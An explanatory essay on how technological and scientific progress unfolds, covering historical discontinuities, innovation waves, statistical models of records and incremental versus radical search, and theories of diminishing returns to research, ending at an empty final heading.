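The group examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump worth more than ten years, and 15 had one worth more than a century. In many of these the earlier trend was too ragged to say what should have come next. Twelve trends had a century-sized jump that clearly broke with the past, and ten events accounted for all of those. Four of the ten were:

| Event | Measure | Before | After | Years of earlier progress |
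|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week | Under a day | 2,085 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight (TNT = 1) | About 2 | About 4,500 | About 7,000 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 30 K | Over 90 K | 140 |

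These figures depend heavily on how we extend the old trend. Explosives had gone from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. If we treat that as exponential growth, at two doublings per millennium, the first nuclear weapons were between five and six thousand years early, which is near AI Impacts' figure. If we treat it as linear growth, they were about three million years early. The choice of trend also matters for the steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for growth that was already accelerating.

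AI Impacts looked for cases of progress that sounded abrupt and offered the public a bounty for suggestions, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that even in this sample, large, clear jumps supplied on average only 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in trends that had at least one. Particle accelerators and telecommunications bandwidth improved fairly smoothly. Famous advances did not reliably produce jumps either. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, partly because the previous drug already worked, although it was much more unpleasant to take.

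Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This suggests that many jumps occur in features nobody had been trying very hard to improve. For example, the German army's Paris Gun, built in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record Grace found was about one mile. But it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly, so such a gun may have been feasible for years before anyone wanted one.

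Superconductors fit the usual account of an insight followed by a burst much better. Between 1911 and 1986 the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 K a year, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled it out above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found it near that limit in a ceramic, a kind of material few would have expected to work. Others quickly tried similar compounds, and by 1988 the record was about 125 K. The first ceramic was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and it mattered mainly because it showed researchers which materials to try.

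Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. If that holds up, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming, which is a form of clustering. But Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and the method itself creates part of the link. When growth speeds up and the observations are far apart, the first new point lands well above the old trend and counts as a jump. Fast growth also may not last. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians broke the height record four more times in about a century, reaching 146.5 metres, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

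### Do major innovations come in waves?

The older debate is about whether innovations in different industries cluster in time. In 1925 the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev reported waves of roughly fifty years in prices and output, and in 1939 Joseph Schumpeter attributed such waves to innovation. In 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that basic innovations, the ones that create new industries, cluster in depressions. He thought that in good times firms prefer to keep profiting from their existing products. When profits fall, they have less to lose, so they develop the radical ideas they had neglected.

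The evidence for this was poor. According to Silverberg's *Long Waves* (2003), critics objected that Mensch had taken his dates from a 1958 book whose cases were not meant to be representative and which focused more on inventions than on their first commercial use. Later researchers tested for waves with methods that assume normally distributed data, although the data were small yearly counts. They also divided history into busy and quiet periods using the dates of the supposed waves, which risks picking out stretches that were busy by chance.

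Silverberg and Verspagen merged two existing lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once, at its earliest listed date. The merged series runs from 1764 to 1976 and never has more than eight innovations in a year. It also trends upward. In the model that de Groot and Franses later fitted to the same series, the underlying rate rises from about 0.3 innovations a year to 2.8. A test for clustering has to account for this trend first, because comparing the counts with a constant rate would show a huge "cluster" in the twentieth century even if the innovations arrived independently.

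Even after allowing for the trend, Silverberg and Verspagen found more variation in the yearly counts of innovations than a Poisson process would produce. If innovations arrive independently at a constant average rate of two a year, the variance of the yearly counts is also two. If the rate is one in half the years and three in the other half, in random order, the variance rises to three. A model with a randomly varying rate of this kind fitted the data better than a pure Poisson model. Tests found no regular rhythm and no sign that clustering persisted from one year to the next. Silverberg concludes that the clustering is real but random, and not the result of innovations triggering one another. On this evidence, some years had unusually many innovations, but they did not form the waves Mensch described.

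De Groot and Franses read the series differently and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They tried every length from 1 to 66 years, kept the five that fitted best and then tested those five on the same data. With that many candidates, some will fit well by chance. The 13-year and 34-year cycles weren't statistically significant even before any correction, and the 5-year and 24-year cycles would fail a simple correction for 66 attempts. The 61-year cycle would pass, but the series covers only three and a half repetitions of it. Their model also used a simpler trend than the curved one Silverberg and Verspagen preferred, and a long cycle can easily fit curvature that the simpler trend misses.

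Their results don't support Mensch's explanation very well either. From 1883 onwards, innovations peaked when the economy was at a low point, as he predicted, but before 1850 they were scarce at the low points.

The patent record is a much larger source of dates. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the texts of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They scored a patent highly if its wording differed from patents of the previous five years but resembled later ones. Words that had been rare until then counted for more, so Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor scored higher for using "alternating current" before the phrase became common. They classed the top-scoring tenth of all patents as breakthroughs.

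Breakthrough patents came in three waves. The first was in the middle and late nineteenth century, with electricity and transport prominent in the 1880s. Chemicals and electricity led the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications led the third, after 1980. In a test of how well the scores used to identify breakthroughs work, about 250 historically important patents ranked above 74% of all patents on average, but those for Morse code and pasteurisation ranked in the bottom fifth.

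Chance can't explain these waves. Breakthrough patents averaged over 5,000 a year, and if they had arrived independently at a constant rate, the yearly total would typically have varied by only about 70. But patents in a growing field are hardly independent, since many firms patent variations on the same idea. Kelly and colleagues warn that a field where firms simply start patenting more, as happened with software, can look more important than it is. A patent wave may therefore reflect one or two new fields and the patents that followed in them, rather than the many unrelated breakthroughs at once that Mensch had in mind.

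The two kinds of data agree in places. De Groot and Franses's combined cycles peak in 1883–1886 and 1934–1936, inside the first two patent waves, and bottom out around 1970, before the third. They also bottom out in the early 1850s, which fits the first wave less well. Innovation probably sped up and slowed down over decades. But three waves, each led by different technologies, are too few to establish a regular cycle or to show that depressions cause innovation.

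### Why totals look smooth when their parts jump

As in the earlier example of a hundred industries, many independent jumps can add up to fairly smooth growth. To see how many it takes, suppose the performance of each technology doubles at random moments, once a decade on average, and stays flat in between. An index averages their growth on a logarithmic scale, giving each technology equal weight. It grows by about 7% a year in the long run, however many technologies it contains. But its growth in a typical year, meaning within one standard deviation of the average, depends very much on the number:

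| Technologies in the index | Chance of a year with no growth | Growth in a typical year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | None, with an occasional doubling |
| 10 | 37% | 0% to 15% |
| 100 | 1 in 22,000 | 5% to 10% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 6.4% to 7.9% |

Each technology is as jumpy in the last row as in the first, but when there are a hundred, a doubling in one of them moves the index by only 0.7%. So we can learn almost nothing from a smooth total about whether the individual technologies improve smoothly.

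The smoothing works only if the jumps are independent and no technology dominates the total. Suppose the yearly gains of any two technologies have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because both use electric motors. An index of a thousand technologies then varies about as much as an index of ten independent ones. Waves in a total are therefore more informative than smoothness. When breakthrough patents rise and fall together across an economy, either the fields share a cause or a few fields are large enough to move the total on their own. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since a few industries led each wave in the patent data.

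Slow adoption further smooths productivity growth, because an invention has little effect on the economy until many people use it. In work that Silverberg describes, innovation predicted productivity growth well, but only after 20 to 30 years. He criticises growth models in which the whole economy runs on one technology and switches to the next instantly, since they produce sudden leaps in national productivity that don't appear in the data.

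Unlike totals, records for the best performance by any method can jump even when every method improves gradually. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had also been improving gradually for sixteen years. The Wright brothers' machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but no aeroplane could cross the ocean until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts calculates that the increase in crossing speed was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

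## What process produces long waits and then clusters of advances?

Lists of dated inventions are usually too short to show whether advances cluster, or why. Researchers can instead propose a simple rule for how people look for improvements, work out the pattern of records it would produce, and compare that pattern with data on very many attempts. In the rule that fits best so far, people mostly change one part of the best existing solution and occasionally start from scratch.

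### Records in a blind search

The simplest rule is the lottery of independent draws described earlier, in which the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records in n attempts is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

where ln n is the natural logarithm. It makes no difference whether the scores follow a bell curve or have a heavy tail, because the argument uses only their ranking. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, notes that researchers can therefore use the formula to test whether a series consists of independent draws, without knowing anything else about the distribution.

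Even blind search produces long plateaus. After n attempts, the chance that the next w attempts all fail to set a record is n/(n + w). So after 100 attempts, the next 100 have an even chance of all failing, and the next 900 have a one-in-ten chance. The chance shrinks so slowly as w grows that the average wait is infinite. Looking back, though, the previous record came on average about halfway between the start and the latest record. Krug concludes that records are predictable only with hindsight.

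Blind search doesn't produce clusters. The review *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) points out that the chance of a record at any attempt doesn't depend on earlier records. A record at attempt 99, for example, doesn't make one at attempt 100 more likely. The number of records therefore varies little between runs. After a thousand attempts, its variance is 5.8, slightly below the mean of 7.5.

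At the other extreme, the chance of success stays constant, which might happen if each attempt built on the last and the room for improvement never shrank. This also produces no clusters, and very long waits practically never happen. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the chance of a hundred failures in a row is about 1 in 38,000.

One reason real fields could fall between these extremes is that more people try over time. In 1975 the statistician Mark Yang calculated that if the pool of athletes grows by a factor a between Olympic Games, the chance of a new record at each Games settles at (a − 1)/a. He estimated growth of about 8%, which gives a 7% chance, too low to explain how often Olympic records fall. Krug instead assumed that the spread of results widens over time. Depending on the distribution, the number of records then grows like ln n, (ln n)² or a power of n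 such as the square root. But in his simulations the number of records varied no more than it would if they were independent, and often less. A widening spread can therefore explain why records come faster than in a blind search, but not why they come in bursts.

### Three patterns in 6.8 million attempts

Yin and Wang looked for all of these features in their nine datasets.

| Domain | Source | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
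|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | Reaxys | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | Protein Data Bank | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | Papers with Code | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine | DREAM | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science | Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science | TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Theoretical computer science | MATLAB contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
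| Motor racing | Formula 1 | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel building | Experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

They first measured the wait from a given point as the number of further attempts needed to reach the next record. For long waits, the probability of a wait of w attempts fell roughly as 1/w², so the chance of waiting longer than w roughly halved each time w doubled. This rules out a constant chance of success, but not blind search, which produces waits with the same kind of tail.

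The count of records does more to separate the theories, since, as mentioned earlier, it fell between the two extremes.

To look for clusters, Yin and Wang compared the number of attempts since the last record with the number until the next one. The two were positively correlated in every domain. Another record tended to follow soon after one was set, but the longer a wait had lasted, the longer it was likely to continue. The number of records also varied far more than it would if they were independent. Progress was therefore somewhat predictable in the short run but very hard to predict in the long run. Yin and Wang report that existing models of records, innovation and cultural change don't reproduce all three patterns.

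Some caution is needed because the variance has to be calculated across different tasks, and mixing high and low rates raises it even without clustering, as with the yearly counts of innovations. For example, if records arrive independently but half the tasks average 5 records and the other half average 15, the mean is 10 and the variance is 35. Pooling tasks of different difficulty can also create a correlation between past and future waits.

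The sources also differ in which attempts they include. A contest site logs every failure, but researchers often don't publish a material or an AI model that falls well short of the best, so records probably look more frequent in those fields than they were. Many sequences are also short. AI benchmarks average 27 attempts, in which blind search yields about four records and even a much faster process might yield only eight. Kaggle supplies 85% of all the attempts, but the same patterns appear in the other eight datasets.

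### Changing one part or starting again

Yin and Wang's explanation treats a solution as a set of parts. Each part has a score, and a weighted sum of these scores gives the solution's performance. An innovator makes one of two kinds of attempt:

- With probability p, the innovator makes a radical attempt and draws new random scores for all the parts.
- Otherwise, the innovator makes an incremental attempt, replacing one part of the best solution with a random draw and leaving the rest alone. Incremental attempts stay with that part until it improves and then move to another.

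The table shows a short run with invented draws. The solution has three equally weighted parts, and every draw is a number between 0 and 100.

| Attempt | What the innovator does | Parts | Total | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts | 40, 75, 20 | 135 | Yes |
| 2 | Changes the first part | 65, 75, 20 | 160 | Yes |
| 3 | Changes the second part | 65, 30, 20 | 115 | No |
| 4 | Changes the second part | 65, 52, 20 | 137 | No |
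| 5 | Redraws everything | 55, 10, 80 | 145 | No |
| 6 | Changes the second part | 65, 88, 20 | 173 | Yes |
| 7 | Changes the third part | 65, 88, 61 | 214 | Yes |
| 8 | Redraws everything | 90, 70, 85 | 245 | Yes |
| 9 | Changes the first part | 35, 70, 85 | 190 | No |
| 10 | Changes the first part | 72, 70, 85 | 227 | No |

The wait after attempt 2 happened because the second part was already fairly good, and only a quarter of draws could beat it. The third part was poor, so it improved at once. The redraw at attempt 8 was lucky, since only about 11% of redraws would have beaten 214. It also left the innovator working on a first part that only one draw in ten can improve, so another wait is likely.

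A simplified version shows where the pattern of records comes from. Leave out the radical attempts and suppose there is always another part that nobody has worked on yet. If a part's current score beats a share u of all possible draws, one attempt fails to improve it with probability u, and w attempts in a row fail with probability u^w. Since the part's score is itself a random draw, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging over it gives

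P(wait > w) = ∫₀¹ u^w du = 1/(w + 1)

Half of all parts improve on the first attempt, but one in ten takes more than nine attempts and one in a hundred takes more than 99. This is the heavy tail in the data, where doubling the length of a wait halves the chance of waiting longer than that.

Adding up 1/(w + 1) for all waits shorter than n gives an average of roughly ln n attempts per record. The innovator therefore sets about n/ln n records in n attempts. The table compares this number with the two extremes.

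| Attempts | Blind search | Changing one part at a time (n/ln n) | Constant chance of one in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 22 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 145 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1,086 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 72,400 | 500,000 |

Each record still takes more attempts as the search goes on, but the number grows slowly. The innovator makes about 7 attempts per record in a run of a thousand attempts, and about 14 in a run of a million. For runs of the same lengths, blind search goes from about 130 attempts per record to about 70,000.

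The same formula explains the clusters. After w failures on a part, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(w + 2), because a part that many attempts have failed to improve is probably already good. After 98 failures, the chance is 1 in 100, and the wait has an even chance of lasting more than another 99 attempts. Once the part improves, the innovator moves to a fresh one and the chance returns to 1 in 2, so records tend to come soon after other records. The longer a plateau has lasted, the longer it will probably continue, whereas in a Poisson process the expected wait never changes.

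Yin and Wang showed mathematically that the main results hold for any share of incremental attempts above zero, which helps explain why fields as different as protein structures and motor racing show similar patterns. That range includes the case where every attempt is incremental. A field could therefore show all three patterns without a single radical advance, even though Yin and Wang describe the interplay between radical and incremental attempts as the key driver of progress. The patterns are good evidence that people improve the best existing solution, but they are much weaker evidence about how often anyone replaces it.

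Radical attempts may also matter because a new approach can supply new parts to improve, as the first ceramic superconductor did. The calculation above assumes a steady supply of parts that nobody has tried to improve. If a solution had only ten parts and nobody ever started over, each part would become its own small blind search. A thousand attempts would then produce roughly 42 improvements, and a million only about 111.

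In this model, people learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. The long waits are not periods of preparation, and no insight organises what people found during them. Because the model still produces plateaus and bursts, that pattern alone is no evidence for the usual account, though the account could still be right, since real researchers do learn from failures.

### When people can see the best solution

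If people can refine the best solution only when they can see it, publishing it should bring more records. Yin and Wang tested this with the MATLAB programming contests, which *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long contests on problems too hard to solve exactly in the time available. In the first six, everyone could see and copy each program as soon as the organisers had scored it. In the other 13, the organisers kept the programs secret for the first two days.

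Participants set about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were open as they did over the same interval when solutions were closed. Within the later contests, record-setting also sped up once the programs became public. This second comparison is stronger because the problem and the participants were the same, and records should normally get harder to set as a contest goes on.

The closed days differed in feedback as well as secrecy. According to Miu and colleagues, participants received no scores on the first closed day, even for their own programs, and learned only their own rank on the second. Some of the speed-up on the third day may have come from participants finally learning which changes had worked.

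Yin and Wang also compared the current record holder with everyone else in data-science contests where competitors kept their solutions private. In the model, the holder's chance of setting another record falls as 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls as 1/n. Between attempts 100 and 10,000, the holder's chance would halve and the others' would fall by a factor of a hundred. In the data, the holders' rate stayed nearly constant over a wide range, and the others' fell roughly as 1/n. Holding the best solution probably helps, but holders are also likely to be more skilled, which alone could produce at least part of the gap.

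Yin and Wang expect the same effect among AI developers. Records should accumulate faster when companies release their models, because others can refine them. If companies keep their models private, outsiders can't examine them and need rarer leaps to overtake them.

More records don't necessarily mean a better search. In an experiment described in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013), 733 people worked on a bioinformatics problem in matched groups. Some groups shared solutions along the way and others only at the end. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects studies of innovation policy, reports in a summary that the groups that shared early improved smoothly but tried fewer approaches. The lab suggests sharing early when an effective approach already exists and waiting until the end when none does. Miu and colleagues similarly found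 that the programs in a contest became more alike over time as participants copied the leader.

### What record counts leave out

Miu and colleagues measured how much each new leader in the MATLAB contests resembled the previous one. Among programs that took the lead, small changes to the leader ("tweaks") outnumbered very different programs ("leaps") by 16 to 1. But the average successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much as the average successful tweak, so leaps made up about 6% of new leaders and about 40% of the total improvement.

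The leaps also built on existing code, unlike the radical attempts in Yin and Wang's model, which start afresh. Every program after the first in a contest reused at least one earlier line, and in only 3.8% of programs were at least half the lines new. Successful leaps drew on about three recent programs on average, compared with two for successful tweaks, so they often seem to have put old code to new uses. A model in which a radical attempt redraws every part at random therefore probably overstates the role of luck in leaps.

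Counting attempts also doesn't show how many years a plateau lasts. If the number of attempts per year grows by 10% annually, blind search produces a new record in about 9% of years indefinitely, even though each record takes more attempts than the last. Under the n/ln n rule, the number of records per year would grow by nearly 10% annually. Yin and Wang's results therefore can't directly show whether advances cluster by date, the question that M'Hamdi and Jeong examined.

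The biggest limitation is probably that each task scores progress on a fixed measure, such as lap time or program quality, so a new kind of machine or a new scientific question doesn't count. The MATLAB contests, for example, gave no credit for making a program do something else useful. These results therefore apply best to improvement within an established problem, and less well to changes such as the move from phlogiston to oxygen, which altered what chemists were trying to explain.

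### Inventions that lead to other inventions

In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) built a model to explain why archaeologists find long periods in which people's tools hardly changed, separated by periods when many new ones appeared. They simulated a population of constant size in which inventions arise in three ways.

The rarest kind of invention is a lucky leap, such as the first fishing net. At each time step, each person has a small, constant chance of making one, whatever tools the population already has. In one simulation, 100 people each had a chance of 0.002, so a leap occurred about once every five steps. Each leap makes between 1 and 20 follow-up inventions possible. These may be things the new tool needs, such as a weight to sink the net, or tools that work on the same principle, such as a net for catching land animals. People can also combine the new tool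 with existing ones, though only some combinations are useful.

With lucky leaps alone, the population gains one tool at a time, and the total grows linearly on average. If each leap also leads to follow-up inventions, it brings a burst of about ten more tools. Combining tools makes later bursts larger. If one in five combinations is useful, a leap adds about two combinations when the population has ten main tools and about twenty when it has a hundred. If people can also combine the combinations, growth becomes exponential on average, though it still comes in steps.

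These bursts occur only if follow-up inventions come much faster than leaps. In the simulation with a leap every five time steps, people had an even chance of finding each follow-up at every step, so they found about 94% of them within four steps. If the chance were 1 in 100, a follow-up would take a hundred steps on average, during which about twenty more leaps would happen. Follow-ups to different leaps would then overlap, and the total would rise fairly smoothly. Kolodny and colleagues usually made follow-ups at least ten times as likely as leaps, which they consider realistic. The same history can also look stepwise over a few hundred time steps and smooth over many thousands.

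A population's set of tools can shrink, unlike a frontier record. When people in the simulation forget a main tool, they also lose its follow-ups and combinations, and getting them back requires another rare leap. A changing environment can also make many tools useless at once. This may explain why some real populations lost whole sets of skills, such as those for making clothing and fire.

The two models explain long waits differently. In the lucky-leap model, leaps follow a Poisson process, so once people have found the follow-ups, a long plateau doesn't make the next leap any more or less likely. In Yin and Wang's model, a long wait is a sign that the current part is hard to improve. Their data favour their explanation for tasks with a fixed score, but the data can't show how new kinds of tools arise.

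The archaeological evidence for the tool model is also fairly weak. The model can produce anything from a straight line to an exponential, depending on the rates chosen, so its general resemblance to the record isn't a demanding test. Kolodny and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, in which a plateau is a balance between inventing tools and forgetting them, and a burst occurs when a change in climate, population or mental ability upsets that balance. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a later paper by the same group, says that lucky leaps may explain small, frequent bursts but probably not the largest upheavals. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, another extension of the model, suggests that large bursts could come from increased contact between populations, which lets each adopt the other's inventions.

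In the basic version of Kolodny and colleagues' model, accumulated knowledge doesn't affect when leaps occur. They also tried a version in which a combination of old tools can itself be groundbreaking and open up new follow-ups, which is closer to the idea that findings build up until someone connects them. In some cases the number of tools then grew faster than exponentially. But in some simulations growth also changed from stepwise to smooth as tools accumulated.

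## Why might each discovery take more work than the last?

A search can slow down even when there are plenty of ideas left to find, because each record is harder to beat than the last. Ideas may also run short. If people make the easiest discoveries first, later ones will take more work, unless discoveries also open up new areas with easy finds of their own. Models of research differ mainly in their assumptions about which of these effects is stronger.

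### Islands and peninsulas

The physicist and historian Gerald Holton (1962), in *Scientific Research and Scholarship*, compared basic research to searching an ocean for a finite number of islands, which stand for interesting ideas. A few ships out of contact with each other find islands at a roughly steady rate. News of their success attracts more ships, and the crews tell each other what they have learned, so the number of undiscovered islands falls faster. Eventually few are left and explorers lose interest.

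Holton guessed that in a lively area of physics, half of the interesting ideas are used up within five to fifteen years. He also thought that the number of researchers peaks only after they have found much of what there is to find. If so, discoveries per researcher fall steeply, because more people are working on fewer remaining ideas. For example, Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that an electric current produces a magnetic field, and studies of the effect multiplied. By 1873, according to Holton, physicists were no longer getting fundamental results from this line of work, or even looking for them.

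If the stock of possible discoveries is finite, each new one takes more work on average, even if all are equally easy to reach. Suppose there are 100 islands and each voyage lands on one at random, including those already on the map. On average, explorers need 69 voyages to find the first 50 islands, 157 more to find the next 40, and 293 more to find the last ten. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) models discovery this way. Better communication would prevent many of the wasted voyages, but if some islands are also harder to reach than others, the last ones will take even more work.

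Holton considered this model "fatally incomplete", because an island may turn out to be a peninsula attached to a larger land mass. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 and seemed to have found all their main properties. Then in 1912 Max von Laue and two colleagues found that crystals diffract X-rays, which transformed the study of both. Henry Moseley's work on X-ray spectra the next year gave physicists a way to study the structure of the atom. In Holton's revised model, discoveries like these start new curves, each with its own quick early finds. Many of the most original researchers move to the new area, and so do many newcomers.

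His numerical example was the particle accelerator. The cyclotron of 1932 soon overtook the first machines, but its energy levelled off because particles gain mass as they approach the speed of light and fall out of step with the machine's alternating voltage. Physicists then built other kinds of accelerator, such as the betatron in 1940. The energy of each design levelled off too, yet the highest available energy rose about tenfold every five years, from roughly 500 million electron volts (MeV) in 1948 to 5,000 MeV in 1953.

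The example shows that new designs can keep a trend going, but progress may still become more expensive. American federal spending on science had grown more than a hundredfold since 1940. A machine's energy also doesn't measure how much physicists learn from it, and Holton warned against confusing the two. Accelerators were already falling behind the trend when he wrote. At the old rate, the best machine of 1960 should have reached about 125,000 MeV, but the new one at Brookhaven, in New York, reached 33,000. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached 6.8 million MeV per beam in 2022, which the old trend would have passed before 1970. Even allowing for its two colliding beams, which make much better use of their energy, it was about thirty years behind the trend.

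### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *Economy of Research*, first published in 1879, that as information becomes more precise, its cost rises faster and faster while its value rises more and more slowly. For example, the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many measurements.

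Nicholas Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, applied a similar idea to science as a whole. He thought nature would never run out of new phenomena, but reaching them would become more expensive. Scientists start with everyday temperatures, pressures and energies, which they can study with their unaided senses. Later they need equipment to create or observe more extreme conditions. Each level of technology allows a limited set of major findings, and once scientists have made them, they need equipment perhaps ten times as powerful. Some of these conditions also have physical limits, such as absolute zero, and each step towards a limit is harder than the last.

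According to *Big and Small* (2010), Martin Harwit found that most important astronomical discoveries resulted from technical innovations and usually came within five years of the new capability. This gives some support to the idea that each instrument's major findings soon run out, but it doesn't show that the next instrument has to cost more.

Rescher had put the argument into numbers in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. He started from what he called Planck's principle of increasing effort, after Max Planck's remark that every advance in science makes the task more difficult. He then proposed a law of logarithmic returns:

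F = K log R

Here F is the number of first-rate discoveries so far, R is the total effort so far and K is a constant. Every doubling of the total effort brings the same number of first-rate discoveries, so if effort grows exponentially, these discoveries arrive at a constant rate.

Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years, its workforce grows by 5% a year, and each doubling of its total effort brings ten first-rate discoveries. The next ten take another 1,000 researcher-years, the ten after that take 2,000, and the following batches take 4,000 and 8,000. Because the workforce is growing, each batch still takes about 14 years. But if the workforce then stops growing, the next batch takes 20 years, the one after that 40, and the one after that 80. Rescher expected science to slow down in this way, without ever stopping, once society could no longer increase the resources it gave to science.

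Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that Rescher had inferred the logarithmic relationship from his observation that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. But the steady rate might also result from how discoveries are counted. If historians or prize committees pick out the few best discoveries of each decade, the number will stay the same however much good work people do.

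Rescher's later book on measuring knowledge has a similar problem. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book measures the significance of new information by its ratio to the information already available. Ten new pages in a field with 100 pages count for as much as 100 new pages in a field with 1,000. Under this definition, knowledge has to grow with the logarithm of information, whatever scientists discover. The review also questions Rescher's use of citations to measure importance, since authors may cite a work at length to discredit it.

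Cotton-Barratt has a more general explanation for logarithmic returns that doesn't depend on instruments. It requires only that the problems in a field vary enormously in how much work they take and that people tend to solve the easiest first. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take one researcher-year, ten that each take 10, ten that each take 100 and ten that each take 1,000. The first ten solutions take 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten take 100, the third ten take 1,000 and the last ten take 10,000. He expects the rule to fail at the very beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower.

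### Price's square-root rule

The historian Derek de Solla Price had proposed a milder rule in 1963. He estimated that about half of a field's papers come from a group of authors no larger than the square root of the total number of authors, so about ten authors would write half the papers in a field of 100, and about a hundred would in a field of 10,000. People have since applied the rule to important work, estimating that a field with N papers has about √N important ones.

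If the number of papers rises from 10,000 to a million, the square-root rule gives ten times as many important papers, while a simple logarithmic rule gives only one and a half times as many first-rate ones. If the total doubles every 14 years, the number of important papers doubles every 28 years under the square-root rule, so important work keeps accelerating even as its share of the total shrinks. First-rate papers accumulate at a constant rate under Rescher's law.

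*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) compared the square-root and logarithmic rules using nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The square root seemed to fit the early phases of each discipline better, and the logarithm the later ones. But the ratio of first-rate contributors to the logarithm of manpower fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that progress comes in cycles.

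Wagner-Döbler found no difference in returns between physics and mathematics. This counts against Rescher's explanation, because nineteenth-century mathematicians hardly needed better instruments, and it fits Cotton-Barratt's, because problems in both subjects vary greatly in difficulty. But Wagner-Döbler measured returns by counting first-rate contributors, and as Cotton-Barratt notes, it's unclear how closely the number of such contributors tracks progress. When Wagner-Döbler looked at new formulas and theorems in mathematics, returns were constant or increasing.

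### How much is a rarer record worth?

A logarithmic law can also arise when the stock of ideas never shrinks. If the number of attempts grows exponentially in the earlier lottery of independent draws, records arrive at a constant rate, as first-rate discoveries do in Rescher's law.

The economist Samuel Kortum wanted to explain why American research employment had risen sharply over forty years while patenting stayed roughly constant and productivity growth neither rose nor fell. In his model, published in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers draw possible production techniques from a fixed distribution, and a technique leads to a patent only if it beats the best one in use. As the best technique improves, fewer draws beat it, so each patent takes more research. Productivity growth also depends on how much each new best technique improves on the last, which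 is determined by the tail of the distribution.

We can estimate the best of n draws by finding the level that one draw in n exceeds. In a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with an index of 2, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √n. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance is e^(−x), so x = ln n. The table also includes a distribution with a ceiling, in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

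| Draws | Best result, Pareto tail | Best result, exponential tail | Best result, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 99.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 99.9999 |

The number of records is the same in all three cases, but their size differs. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws raises the best result tenfold with the Pareto tail and only doubles it with the exponential. A typical record with the Pareto tail beats the previous one by about 41%, no matter how many came before. Each record with the exponential tail adds the same amount on average, so the percentage gain shrinks as the record grows.

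This greatly affects how much effort steady growth requires. To raise the best result by 2% a year with the Pareto tail, researchers need to increase the total number of draws by about 4% a year, indefinitely. With the exponential tail, the required increase is about 10% a year when the total is 100 draws, 20% when it is 10,000 and 32% when it is a million. With a ceiling, 2% growth soon becomes impossible. So breakthroughs can become rarer without slowing progress, but only if those that still occur are large enough.

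Kortum chose the Pareto tail because it could produce steady growth from a growing research effort. He didn't measure the tail directly, which would be difficult because it consists of the rarest techniques, most of which nobody has tried. His basic model also treats research as blind draws, but Yin and Wang found that records in their data came more often than blind search would produce.

### More combinations than anyone can try

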